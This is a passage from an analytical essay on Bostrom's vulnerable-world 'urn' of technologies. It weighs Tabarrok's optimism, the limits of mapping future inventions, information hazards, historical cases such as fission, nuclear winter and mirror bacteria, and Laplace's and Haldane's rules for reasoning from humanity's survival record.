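Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022) makes the most developed case for optimism. The essay defends political liberty and rapid technological progress against Bostrom's proposals. Tabarrok accepts that black balls may exist but argues that other inventions can counter them. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could counter bioterrorism. People might protect themselves even against easy nukes by building explosion-resistant buildings or living much further apart. Wealth also helps, because richer societies can afford more safety.

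If every black ball has its own antidote, the risk depends on the order in which they arrive. Tabarrok argues that humanity does better by drawing many balls at once, because a black ball and its antidote may then come out together. In an urn that holds only those two balls, drawing both at once eliminates the risk.

The benefit of drawing several balls at once is much smaller in a larger urn. Suppose there are 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote, and that drawing the black ball before the antidote is fatal. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes first half the time, so the chance of survival is 50 per cent. If they draw ten at a time, the two balls come out together with probability 9/99, or about 9 per cent, and the chance of survival rises only to about 55 per cent. If there are ten black balls, each with its own antidote, a civilization that draws one ball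 at a time survives only if every antidote comes out before its black ball. The chance of that is 1 in 2^10, or about 0.1 per cent.

Tabarrok's argument for speed is stronger, because drawing a black ball may not be fatal at once. Suppose a new weapon brings a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until an antidote arrives. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 39 per cent. If all research runs twice as fast and the antidote arrives in 25 years, the risk is about 22 per cent. However, the antidote has to be deployed as well as discovered. Somebody may need to use the weapon only once, in one place, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people. If factories, treaties and vaccination campaigns take as long as ever, faster research shortens only part of the dangerous period.

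An antidote could be defined as something cheap and quick enough to work in time, but then there is no guarantee that every black ball has one. Tabarrok thinks antidotes are almost certainly plentiful, because humanity's record suggests that at most about one ball in 500 million is black. But even a great many white balls may not include one that counters a particular black ball.

He also reasons that if a fully developed technological civilization would be stable, some future technology must disarm every risky technology. This inference is correct, but stability is an assumption, and he says that nobody can be confident about why such a civilization would or wouldn't be stable.

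Nielsen raises the possibility of "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what other technologies existed. One example, which he considers implausible, is an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. A self-replicating machine or organism that is easy to make and hard to stop is an example he takes more seriously. Tabarrok's argument would fail if even one dominant recipe were within reach. Nobody has shown that one exists or given a general reason why none can.

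Tabarrok suggests one possible reason of this kind, only as an example of a theory that could settle the question. Perhaps conservation of energy guarantees that anyone who can easily wreck civilization could use the same technology to make it far more robust. He says that few people have proposed such theories and nobody has confirmed one. His example looks doubtful, because on the magnesium planet the destructive energy is already stored in the sand. The person who starts the fire supplies only a spark, which wouldn't be enough to build anything.

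### Looking into the urn

If general arguments can't settle the number, perhaps people could find out what is in the urn by examining it more closely. The simple version of the urn rules this out, but Bostrom makes four corrections to it:

- The balls have different textures, and texture is correlated with colour, so people get some idea of what a ball is like before they draw it.
- Strings or elastic bands connect some of the balls, so pulling out one drags others along with it.
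- The urn is shaped like a tube, because some technologies have to come before others. No society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes.
- Many hands reach in at once, belonging to a crowd of people who want money, glory and citations.

Some dangerous technologies can be recognized before they are developed, just as some balls in the urn can be recognized by their texture before they are drawn. Research on biological weapons, for example, is clearly dangerous before it produces any results. Tabarrok agrees that people can foresee the most immediate effects of a technology but thinks they soon lose this ability for later ones. If nuclear war or artificial intelligence killed billions of people, quantum mechanics or the basic design of the modern computer would turn out to have been a black ball, and no one could have predicted that when they were developed.

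A theory may be harmless in itself and still bring dangerous applications within reach, and those applications may be too distant for anybody to foresee. The order of discovery also matters. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which has very different effects depending on whether it arrives before or after many countries have deployed long-range missiles. Even someone who knew every possible technology would therefore need to know the order of discovery to judge the danger. No single person or government decides that order, because many people make discoveries.

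In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks that people should still try to identify dangerous technologies in advance. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random, which leaves society able only to react to new technologies. He would prefer a map of possible technologies, similar to the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show which inventions a player needs before others become available. Researchers could use the map to find the catastrophic technologies, which Bostrom calls black balls, and avoid developing them.

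His main argument is that technology is easier to map than abstract science or art. Even a brilliant invention has to go through development, testing and improvement, and engineers can usually justify each step in terms of technologies that already exist. He compares the task to repairing a car. The owner has no idea which of the tens of thousands of parts has failed, but a good mechanic can find the fault without knowing every part in detail, because he has a mental map of what the main groups do.

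The comparison makes the task sound easier than it is. Mechanics can have such a map because people designed the car and thousands of similar cars have broken down. Nobody designed the space of possible technologies, and most of it has no record of failures to learn from. Ćirković also mentions methods that rank technologies by combining expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations, and cites a study that applied them to the aerospace industry. Those methods help people choose among options that somebody has already described, but finding options that nobody has thought of is a different problem.

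Exploratory engineering is the study of techniques that are compatible with known physics and could plausibly be within reach of future scientists, though no one can build them yet. An engineer can sometimes show that a machine is possible decades before anybody has the tools to make it. This method can put a lower bound on N, but not an upper bound. If exploratory engineers showed that five existential-scale powers were possible and within reach, N would be at least five. If they found none, there could still be any number that depend on undiscovered physics or biology.

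The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason to think that this gap is permanent. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no one can predict by scientific methods what science will discover. If people could work out today what they will only learn tomorrow, they would already know it. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. Nobody can draw a complete map of technology for the same reason, since adding the technologies that depend on undiscovered science would require having already made the discoveries.

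Popper's argument doesn't rule out Ćirković's project. Exploratory engineering works out the consequences of what people already know, and the argument doesn't apply to that. It also allows for general limits. Physicists can be confident that no future machine will create energy from nothing, without knowing anything else about future machines. Nor does the argument show that a count is impossible in principle, since people can sometimes estimate how many things they have missed without being able to describe them. Biologists estimate the number of undiscovered species from the rate at which new ones turn up. But they can do this because they have already found a great many species, and humanity has no comparable collection of existential-scale powers. In the earlier sum, mapping could therefore improve estimates of R, the number of named candidates that are real, while leaving U, the number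 of unimagined powers, almost as uncertain as before.

Ćirković expects critics to say that the space is too complex to map, and answers that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris, and in 1949 von Neumann concluded that computers were close to their limits. Ćirković concedes that this doesn't prove the problem solvable, but he thinks it puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. The same examples are at least as good evidence for the sceptic, because if Wright and von Neumann couldn't foresee what aeroplanes and computers would do, mapping technologies that don't exist yet is likely to be very hard.

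### The cost of looking

Even a partial list of the technologies that could cause an existential catastrophe could be dangerous to make. Bostrom calls a risk that comes from spreading true information an "information hazard", for instance when the information enables somebody to cause harm. The list would be useful to governments that wanted to avoid these technologies, but also to the few people who wanted to develop one.

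How much harm the map could do depends on what else an attacker would need. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that, apart from the plutonium and the explosives, a crude bomb would take only a few things from a hardware store. He refused to describe one especially simple method. Nielsen reports that the physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked through the design himself. The published hint did limited damage because plutonium is hard to get. If a dangerous technology required only common materials, a similar hint might be most of what an attacker needed.

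Even a warning without technical details can attract people to the technology it describes. According to Nielsen, early warnings about artificial intelligence seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to start what are now the leading AI companies. He admits that he is also drawn to such questions. Whether there is an easy way to make antimatter or a nuclear weapon is a fascinating scientific puzzle, but he thinks scientists ought to resist trying to prove that there is.

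Bostrom notes that openness also has advantages, since publishing a danger lets more people work on countermeasures, and a government that justifies drastic policies with secret information becomes dangerously unaccountable. Secrecy also requires trusting whoever holds the information. Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would deliberately look for black balls, because destructive technologies would help it stay in power.

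The value of searching for dangerous technologies depends largely on how soon others would have found them. Suppose researchers discover a danger that others would have found 20 years later. If they keep it secret and use the time well, society gains up to 20 years to prepare, but if the secret leaks immediately, the danger arrives 20 years early. Searching is easier to justify for dangers that will soon be obvious anyway. It is hardest to justify for remote dangers that people might otherwise never have found, although a search would add the most to our knowledge of those.

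This caution also distorts the public evidence. Nielsen observes that the most direct way to persuade people of an existential risk is to describe in detail how it could happen, which most people are wisely reluctant to do. If researchers who find convincing dangers tend to keep quiet, published work will contain fewer well-specified dangers than researchers know about. A shortage of detailed public examples is then weaker evidence for a small N than it appears.

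## How past dangers were found, missed and withdrawn

Earlier lists of dangers give some idea of how far to trust today's. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to name the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, because nobody had yet discovered fission, spliced a gene or built an electronic computer. But scientists have also feared dangers that later looked small.

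### Fission and its doubters

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed when he read about the speech in *The Times*, and he soon thought of a way to get that power. If an element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, each reaction would set off two more. He patented the idea in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he saw that it might lead to a bomb.

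Rutherford was right about every reaction then known. Physicists split nuclei by firing particles at them, and most of the particles missed, so they put in far more energy than they got out. Szilard didn't know of a suitable element either, and he spent years investigating the wrong ones. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and almost certainly split it, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. That year the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann didn't identify the fragments until December 1938.

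The error of Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief military adviser, is harder to excuse. Nielsen recounts that in 1945, when the Manhattan Project had been running for more than two years, Leahy told Truman that the atomic bomb project was a foolish mistake: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." His expertise was in chemical explosives, which work on a different principle, though he had also been a physics and chemistry teacher at the US Naval Academy.

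Rutherford was wrong because nobody had made the crucial discovery, so the danger was beyond anyone's knowledge. Other people had already made that discovery when Leahy was wrong, which shows that a list can also be incomplete because its compilers asked the wrong experts.

### Dangers recognized late

Smoke from fires may be the most dangerous effect of nuclear weapons, but nobody described it for the first 37 years that the weapons existed. Military planners had studied blast, heat and fallout, and in 1975 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had considered dust and damage to the ozone layer. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests would also fill the air with smoke. The next year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that the smoke from a 5,000-megatonne war could cause what they called a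 "nuclear winter", blocking enough sunlight to cool the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25°C.

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that a more detailed model of the atmosphere gave much milder cooling than earlier estimates, and they judged the most apocalyptic outcomes very unlikely. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a newer climate model and found that the cooling from a full-scale nuclear war would be severe and last for years. Researchers still disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to stay aloft. A list of threats to civilization written in 1960 would probably have included nuclear war, so Crutzen and Birks added a mechanism to a known threat rather than a new threat.

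Greenhouse warming took even longer to recognize. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 degrees. He expected the change to be slow and mostly pleasant. Some physicists wrongly objected that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed all the heat it could. The hypothesis began to gain support in the 1960s, and most governments treated warming as a serious risk only from the 1980s, about 90 years after Arrhenius's calculation. Part of the delay was reasonable, since people in 1896 burned only a small fraction of the fossil fuel burned in 1980. Few researchers now expect warming to cause an existential catastrophe by itself, though it could make other dangers worse.

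By contrast, an experiment with mousepox revealed the danger at once. In 2001 Ronald Jackson and colleagues in Australia reported that a virus they had altered while working on a contraceptive to control plagues of mice unexpectedly killed mice of a strain that normally survives the disease. Nielsen writes that the virus was 100 per cent lethal to vaccinated mice, but Jackson and colleagues reported only "significant mortality" among recently vaccinated animals. Later that year two other researchers in Canberra, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued that earlier results had made the outcome predictable. If they were right, the experimenters had failed to connect warning signs that were already in print.

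The mousepox experiment showed that researchers can create a more dangerous pathogen while looking for something else. That complicates any attempt to keep dangerous research separate from the rest, since a reviewer in 2000 would have seen a project on pest control. Mousepox doesn't infect people, and the experiment didn't establish that anyone could make a human virus with the same properties.

### Mirror bacteria

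Mirror bacteria are the most recent major addition to the list, and some of the people who added them had been working towards making them.

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning that they can exist in two forms that mirror each other, as a left hand mirrors a right. Life overwhelmingly uses one form of each molecule. Its proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, and its DNA and RNA of "right-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium or yet knows how to.

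The possible danger of mirror life had been on record for decades. In 1992, after a team reported the first mirror-image protein, chemists wrote to *Science* that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life" and that its makers should think hard before starting. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), given at a workshop on mirror life, quoted this letter and a 2010 *Wired* article, which noted that mirror life would have no predators or diseases to limit it. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that synthetic biologists didn't seriously weigh these warnings at the time, because mirror organisms seemed too far from anything chemists could make.

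By 2019, the prospect of making mirror bacteria seemed close enough to excite researchers. That February, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended, told Ornes that everybody there thought the idea was cool. He also recalled that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists attended. The foundation then awarded two grants for work towards building and "safely" deploying mirror cells. The grants came to nearly $4 million, according to the US Congressional Research Service (CRS, 2025).

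In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks, began funding the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity, including mirror life. He grew worried, and in February 2022 he consulted David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists with the same hope, but none could reassure him. Through late 2023 and early 2024 a larger group tried to refute the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. It included Kate Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 funding and who told Ornes that she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks herself.

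They failed to refute it. In December 2024 Adamala and 37 others published their warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that most of them had at first doubted that the bacteria could pose major risks.

Their argument about immunity is that immune systems detect invaders largely by shape, and receptors that fit the molecules of ordinary bacteria would fit mirror versions badly or not at all. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Ornes that he was unworried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier stages of an immune response, in which cells have to detect an invader and bind to it using receptors that are themselves chiral. Adamala and colleagues also cite experiments in which isolated mirror proteins resisted the processing that normally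 precedes an immune response and did not reliably provoke antibodies.

Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and healthy animals clear them. If the body failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host. Very different species could share this weakness. Jonathan Jones, a co-author, said in a statement from TSL, a British plant science laboratory, that mirror bacteria would most likely be invisible to plants' immune receptors.

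The ecological argument is similar. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them, and most natural antibiotics might not work on them. A mirror bacterium could therefore spread like an invasive species with few natural enemies. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they don't estimate how likely this is. They also doubt that anyone could undo a release, because mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect particular people and places but not the whole biosphere. Safeguards built into the organism wouldn't solve the problem, since somebody could later remove them.

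A speaker at a US National Academies workshop said that the hazards of mirror life depend mostly on two assumptions, that it would have few predators and that immune systems would not recognize it. Critics have questioned both the assumptions and the conclusion. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage", and he told Ornes that it ranks about 382nd on his list of threats to the human race. Others note that glycans, the sugar chains on cell surfaces, already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, including in pathogens, and that immune systems can recognize both.

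Another objection is that the mismatch would also hinder the bacterium. If its molecules didn't fit ours, it would have trouble eating much of what it found, and the tools pathogens usually use to attack a host might fail. Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no handedness and are common enough, even inside hosts, for many bacteria to grow on. They add that an invader wouldn't need special tools if nothing were fighting it. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on how badly the immune response fails, which is the least certain part of the argument. Evidence about single molecules may not carry over to a whole organism that is multiplying and damaging tissue.

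The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarizes a September 2025 workshop where speakers reported that significant evidence for assessing the threat from mirror organisms is lacking. Their opinions varied widely on how immune systems would respond, and they asked whether a mirror organism could survive in nature. The proceedings present these as individual views, not as a consensus.

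Researchers could reduce some of the uncertainty about mirror life without making anything dangerous. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has run computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work on a mirror bacterium. The centre has also proposed laboratory tests of immune recognition that would not bring mirror life any closer. The largest claims are much harder to test. Members of the National University of Singapore, which co-hosted a conference on the subject in September 2026, call many of the risks scientific extrapolations in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They point out that nobody can confirm some of these risks, such as unchecked spread through the environment, without creating the organism.

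Official bodies have mostly sided with the warning:

- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* brief rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high".
- A policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July classes the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and bars federal funding for it. The policy doesn't prohibit privately funded work, which would require further legislation.

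None of these bodies had experimental results from a mirror organism, and they relied heavily on the analysis behind the *Science* article. Their agreement therefore shows that the argument persuaded them, but adds much less evidence that it is correct. Similarly, several authors gave up projects of their own, which is a good reason to think them sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right.

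Scientists who accept the danger still disagree about how early research should stop. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the cellular machines that make proteins, because she thinks getting from there to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror ribosomes could help produce useful medicines and that they are still far from a living organism. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that American policymakers start work on laws and treaties early, because these take a long time, and treat countermeasures only as "constrained contingencies".

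There is probably time to argue about it. Some of the people who wrote the warning said in Think Global Health that they thought someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and Ireland reports that they know of nobody still trying. But related work continues. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The cell isn't alive, and Quanta Magazine notes that it needs a constant supply of food and ribosomes.

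Mirror bacteria were named as a possible danger in 1992, but for most of the next 30 years the people who could have assessed that danger either hadn't heard of it or hadn't taken it seriously. Nobody knows how many other warnings in old letters pages have been overlooked.

### Dangers that shrank

Biologists had halted their own work once before. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus or for antibiotic resistance might escape and spread among people. In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued rules the following year. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that the meeting was messier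 than its reputation suggests, with eminent scientists on both sides. He said it began working on guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability.

The fear faded quickly. Specialists concluded in the late 1970s that the weakened strain most commonly used in laboratories was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and the institutes began relaxing their rules in 1979. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later said publicly that he regretted it. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that researchers had since done countless such experiments and that, as far as anyone knew, none had endangered public health.

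The record stayed clean as the rules loosened and the number of experiments grew enormously, so the explanation is probably that the original danger was small, not that the precautions worked. This conclusion applies to the routine experiments that worried people in 1975, but not to everything recombinant DNA makes possible, which includes the Australian mousepox virus. A cautious reader would therefore remove "ordinary gene splicing" from the list and leave "engineered pathogens" on it.

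The apparent danger from "grey goo" shrank in a similar way. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If each machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one would become more than 68 billion (2^36) in ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if they had enough material, though he expected them to run out long before then. He still warned that tough, omnivorous replicators might consume the biosphere, and the idea became famous, particularly after the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about it in *Wired* in 2000.

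Drexler revised the warning himself. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that useful molecular manufacturing wouldn't need free-roaming replicators. A fixed factory, supplied with power and prepared chemicals, would be more efficient, and its parts couldn't replicate out of control. They argued that nobody would make grey goo by accident, because making it would take difficult, deliberate engineering with no commercial purpose. They didn't rule it out, but they were more worried that people would use molecular manufacturing to make new weapons.

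Drexler had a motive for this revision, because the scare had embarrassed the field he had spent his career promoting. His argument still seems sound, since an engineer has little reason to make a manufacturing tool that can gather its own raw materials. Leaving out that ability makes an accident much less likely but does almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse, so the revision lowers p for nanotechnology without showing that N is smaller. The fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere was withdrawn more completely, because the process turned out to be impossible.

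### Why there is no rate of discovery

Informed people have repeatedly overlooked or dismissed serious candidates, so it would be odd to assume that the 2026 list is complete. Other fears have been withdrawn, which is an equally good reason to expect that some entries on the list will turn out to be false alarms.

Five discoveries are too few to show how often new dangers turn up. If fission, nuclear winter, greenhouse warming, mousepox and mirror bacteria were a fair sample of the discoveries made between 1933 and 2024, the rate would be five in 91 years, or about one every 18 years. But even if such discoveries arrived at random and at a steady rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about one every 8 years to one every 56.

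These cases aren't a fair sample. They are famous because they make good stories, usually about an expert who was embarrassingly wrong. Worries that specialists checked and dropped within a month have mostly left no trace, so past fears look much more reliable than they were. Real dangers that everyone still dismisses are also missing, because nobody can yet identify them as mistakes, and this makes past lists look more complete than they were. There is no way to tell which effect is larger.

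The dates are also open to interpretation. The discovery of mirror bacteria could be dated to 1992 or 2024. The chemist Frederick Soddy speculated in 1904 that whoever learned to release the energy in atoms could destroy the Earth, so the recognition of nuclear weapons could be dated to 1904 instead of 1933. Nuclear winter might not count as a separate discovery, since nuclear war was already on the list, and mousepox could be counted under engineered pathogens. Someone who accepted all the same facts but made these choices differently could count two discoveries since 1933 instead of five.

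Hindsight makes the verdicts look firmer than they are. Rutherford seems foolish because uranium splits and releases spare neutrons. If no element did, historians would remember Szilard, if at all, for patenting a process that didn't work. Several of the verdicts may still change, as those on nuclear winter already have. It is disputed whether any of the five cases could cause an existential catastrophe, so even a perfect record of them would measure only how fast people identify possible dangers.

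People also put more effort into searching now. In 1933 nobody had the job of looking for ways civilization might end. By 2019 a foundation was paying a biologist to do so, and his worries about mirror bacteria appeared in *Science* five years later. More candidates may appear in the coming decades simply because more people are looking for them.

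## What humanity's survival so far can show

People have made a vast number of inventions, and none has ended civilization. Many take this as good evidence that dangerous technologies are rare, and it is a much larger sample than five famous scares.

The sample consists of inventions that didn't lead to a catastrophe, so it is mainly evidence about black balls, the technologies that destroy civilization by default. It is much weaker evidence about existential-scale powers that people hold without disaster. Nuclear arsenals may be one of these. If they had carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe every year since 1945, humanity would still have had about a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. Survival therefore doesn't show that N is zero, or even that H, the number of powers people already hold, is zero.

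### A thousand harmless inventions

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what is now called the rule of succession, a way to reason from an unbroken record. Let θ be the share of possible inventions that are harmless. Suppose that, before looking at the record, someone considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Statisticians call this starting belief a uniform prior.

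If the share is θ, the chance that n inventions in a row are harmless is θ^n. Averaged over all values of θ, this comes to 1/(n + 1). The chance that n + m in a row are harmless is 1/(n + m + 1) by the same reasoning. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m are harmless, given that the first n were:

chance that the next m are all harmless = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Suppose that humanity has made 1,000 inventions that could have been black balls, and that all were harmless. The chance that the next one is a black ball is then only 1 in 1,002. But the chance that the next 1,000 are all harmless is 1,001/2,001, so the chance that at least one of them is a black ball is about 50 per cent.

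Laplace's own example shows a problem with this. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), he assumed that the Earth was 5,000 years old and that the sun had therefore risen 1,826,213 times. His rule gave a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that it would not rise the next day. But the same rule gives only an even chance that it will rise every day for the next 5,000 years, which nobody believes.

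The trouble comes from the uniform prior, which, as *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) explains, gives zero probability to a law without exceptions. Anyone who applies it to the urn therefore assumes, before looking at any inventions, that the urn contains black balls. Given enough draws, the rule makes ruin practically certain, however many safe draws came before.

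In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed remedying this by giving the exceptionless law a probability of its own. Suppose that someone starts with even odds on whether there are any black balls and, if there are some, considers every possible share of black balls equally likely. A run of 1,000 harmless inventions is certain if there are no black balls and has a 1 in 1,001 chance if there are some. After such a run, the odds that there are none rise from even to 1,001 to 1, a probability of about 99.9 per cent. Ruin in the next 1,000 inventions now requires both that black balls exist (1 in 1,002) and that one turns up (about 1 in 2). The risk is about 0.05 per cent, a thousand times lower than Laplace's rule gives for the same record.

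The statistician Harold Jeffreys made a similar proposal. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), he set aside some prior probability for both extremes, "all" and "none". The first harmless invention ruled out the hypothesis that all inventions are ruinous.

Haldane's even odds are as much an assumption as Laplace's uniform prior. The table shows how the same 1,000 harmless inventions would change several starting beliefs. All the figures are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk.

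| Starting belief | Probability of no black balls after the record | Risk over the next 1,000 inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Every share equally likely | 0 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 that there are none, otherwise every share equally likely | 50% | 25% |
| Even odds that there are none, otherwise every share equally likely | 99.9% | 0.05% |
| Even odds that there are none, otherwise exactly 1 invention in 10,000 is a black ball | 52.5% | 4.5% |

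The last row is the most realistic of the four because it compares "none" with a plausible alternative. In Haldane's version, the alternative gives an even chance that more than half of all inventions destroy civilization, which almost any record of survival would refute. If only one invention in 10,000 is a black ball, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 inventions in a row would be harmless, so the record barely distinguishes this case from an urn with no black balls.

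If 0.3 per cent of inventions were black balls, the chance of a thousand harmless inventions in a row would be only about 5 per cent, so after such a run the true share is probably lower. Even if black balls are that rare, many could remain. If people go on to make a million more inventions and one in 10,000 is a black ball, 100 black balls are still to come.

### What counts as a draw

Nobody has counted humanity's inventions, and it isn't obvious what to count. Robert Harling's *A toy model for technological existential risk* (Effective Altruism Forum, 2020) applied Laplace's rule to Bostrom's urn in four ways to estimate the chance of drawing a black ball in the next century.

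- Counting each year since the beginning of agriculture as one draw gives about 10,000 draws so far and 100 to come. The risk is about 1 per cent.
- Counting only the last 250 years, when most modern technology appeared, gives about 28 per cent.
- Counting each year of each person's life gives about 620 billion draws since 1750 and a trillion in the next century. The risk is 62 per cent.
- Counting each billion dollars of economic output as a draw gives 90 per cent, because output in the next century would be almost ten times the total since 1750 if it grew by 2 per cent a year.

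The size of the unit, which Harling wondered about, hardly matters when the numbers are large, because the risk is then close to m/(n + m), the share of all inventing, past and future, that falls in the next century. Counting every $2 billion as a draw instead of every $1 billion halves both n and m and leaves the risk unchanged. The choice that matters is whether inventions are assumed to keep pace with years, people or money, and the four answers differ so much because population and output have grown so fast. Harling advises against taking the model too literally, and his figures all depend on the uniform prior. Even so, his main conclusion is sensible. If most inventing is still to come, the inventions so far, none of which has caused an existential catastrophe, are a small sample of what people will eventually make.

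### Why inventions are not random draws

Laplace's rule assumes that the order of the draws doesn't matter, so the first invention is as good a guide to the next one as the most recent. This is false of technology, because later inventions build on earlier ones and give people new powers. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases more than ten million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Farmers once changed living things only by choosing which ones to breed, but in 2002 researchers in New York assembled a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence.

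We can therefore learn little about future inventions from most of the harmless ones in history. Ploughs and looms, for example, could not have ended civilization. If only 50 of the 1,000 inventions in the illustration were powerful enough to be a real test, n is 50. With that value, Laplace's rule gives a 95 per cent risk over the next 1,000 inventions. Haldane's even odds give about 1.8 per cent, which is still low but more than 30 times the earlier figure. Harling mentions the same possibility, that the black balls are further down in the urn, but is not sure how to include it.

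Some of the recent inventions also haven't existed long enough for us to know whether they're safe. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants in 1928, and chemists didn't work out until 1974 that these compounds could destroy the ozone layer. Until then, anyone would have counted them as harmless. An invention from 2020 might have a similar danger that nobody has discovered yet.

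Other trends make later inventions less dangerous than their power suggests. People have developed defences as well as weapons. Antibiotics, for example, can now cure the plague that killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. Researchers also look for things people want rather than drawing at random, and they sometimes stop when they see a danger, as the scientists working towards mirror bacteria did. So the chance that a new invention is a black ball could be rising or falling, but the formula treats it as constant.

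Knowing why past inventions were harmless helps more than counting them. Harling points out that the model leaves out what people know about each technology, including what it was and some sense of how hard it is to cause devastation with it. For instance, the scarcity of fissile material is reassuring about plutonium bombs but not about pathogens.

### Who is left to look back

A clean record may also be misleading because only survivors can examine it, a bias called an observation selection effect. Nuño Sempere raised this objection in a comment on Harling's post. If the risk of extinction had been 10 per cent a year for the past 250 years, humanity would almost certainly be extinct. But any survivors who used Laplace's rule would have put the next year's risk at about 0.4 per cent, which is 25 times too low.

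In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom developed the idea for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. No one will find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, because such an impact would have left nobody to find it. Ćirković and his colleagues call the part of the past hidden in this way the anthropic shadow, and think it leads people to underestimate the risk from the largest disasters.

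Ćirković and colleagues illustrate this with a supervolcano. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of an eruption in a given period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Humanity then reaches the end of the period either because there is no eruption (50 per cent) or because there is one and people survive it (5 per cent). Only 5/55, or one in 11, of the histories in which humanity survives contain an eruption. Survivors who took that figure as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the eruption, the larger the factor. For an event that would certainly kill everyone, the factor is infinite, and they conclude that history is then no guide.

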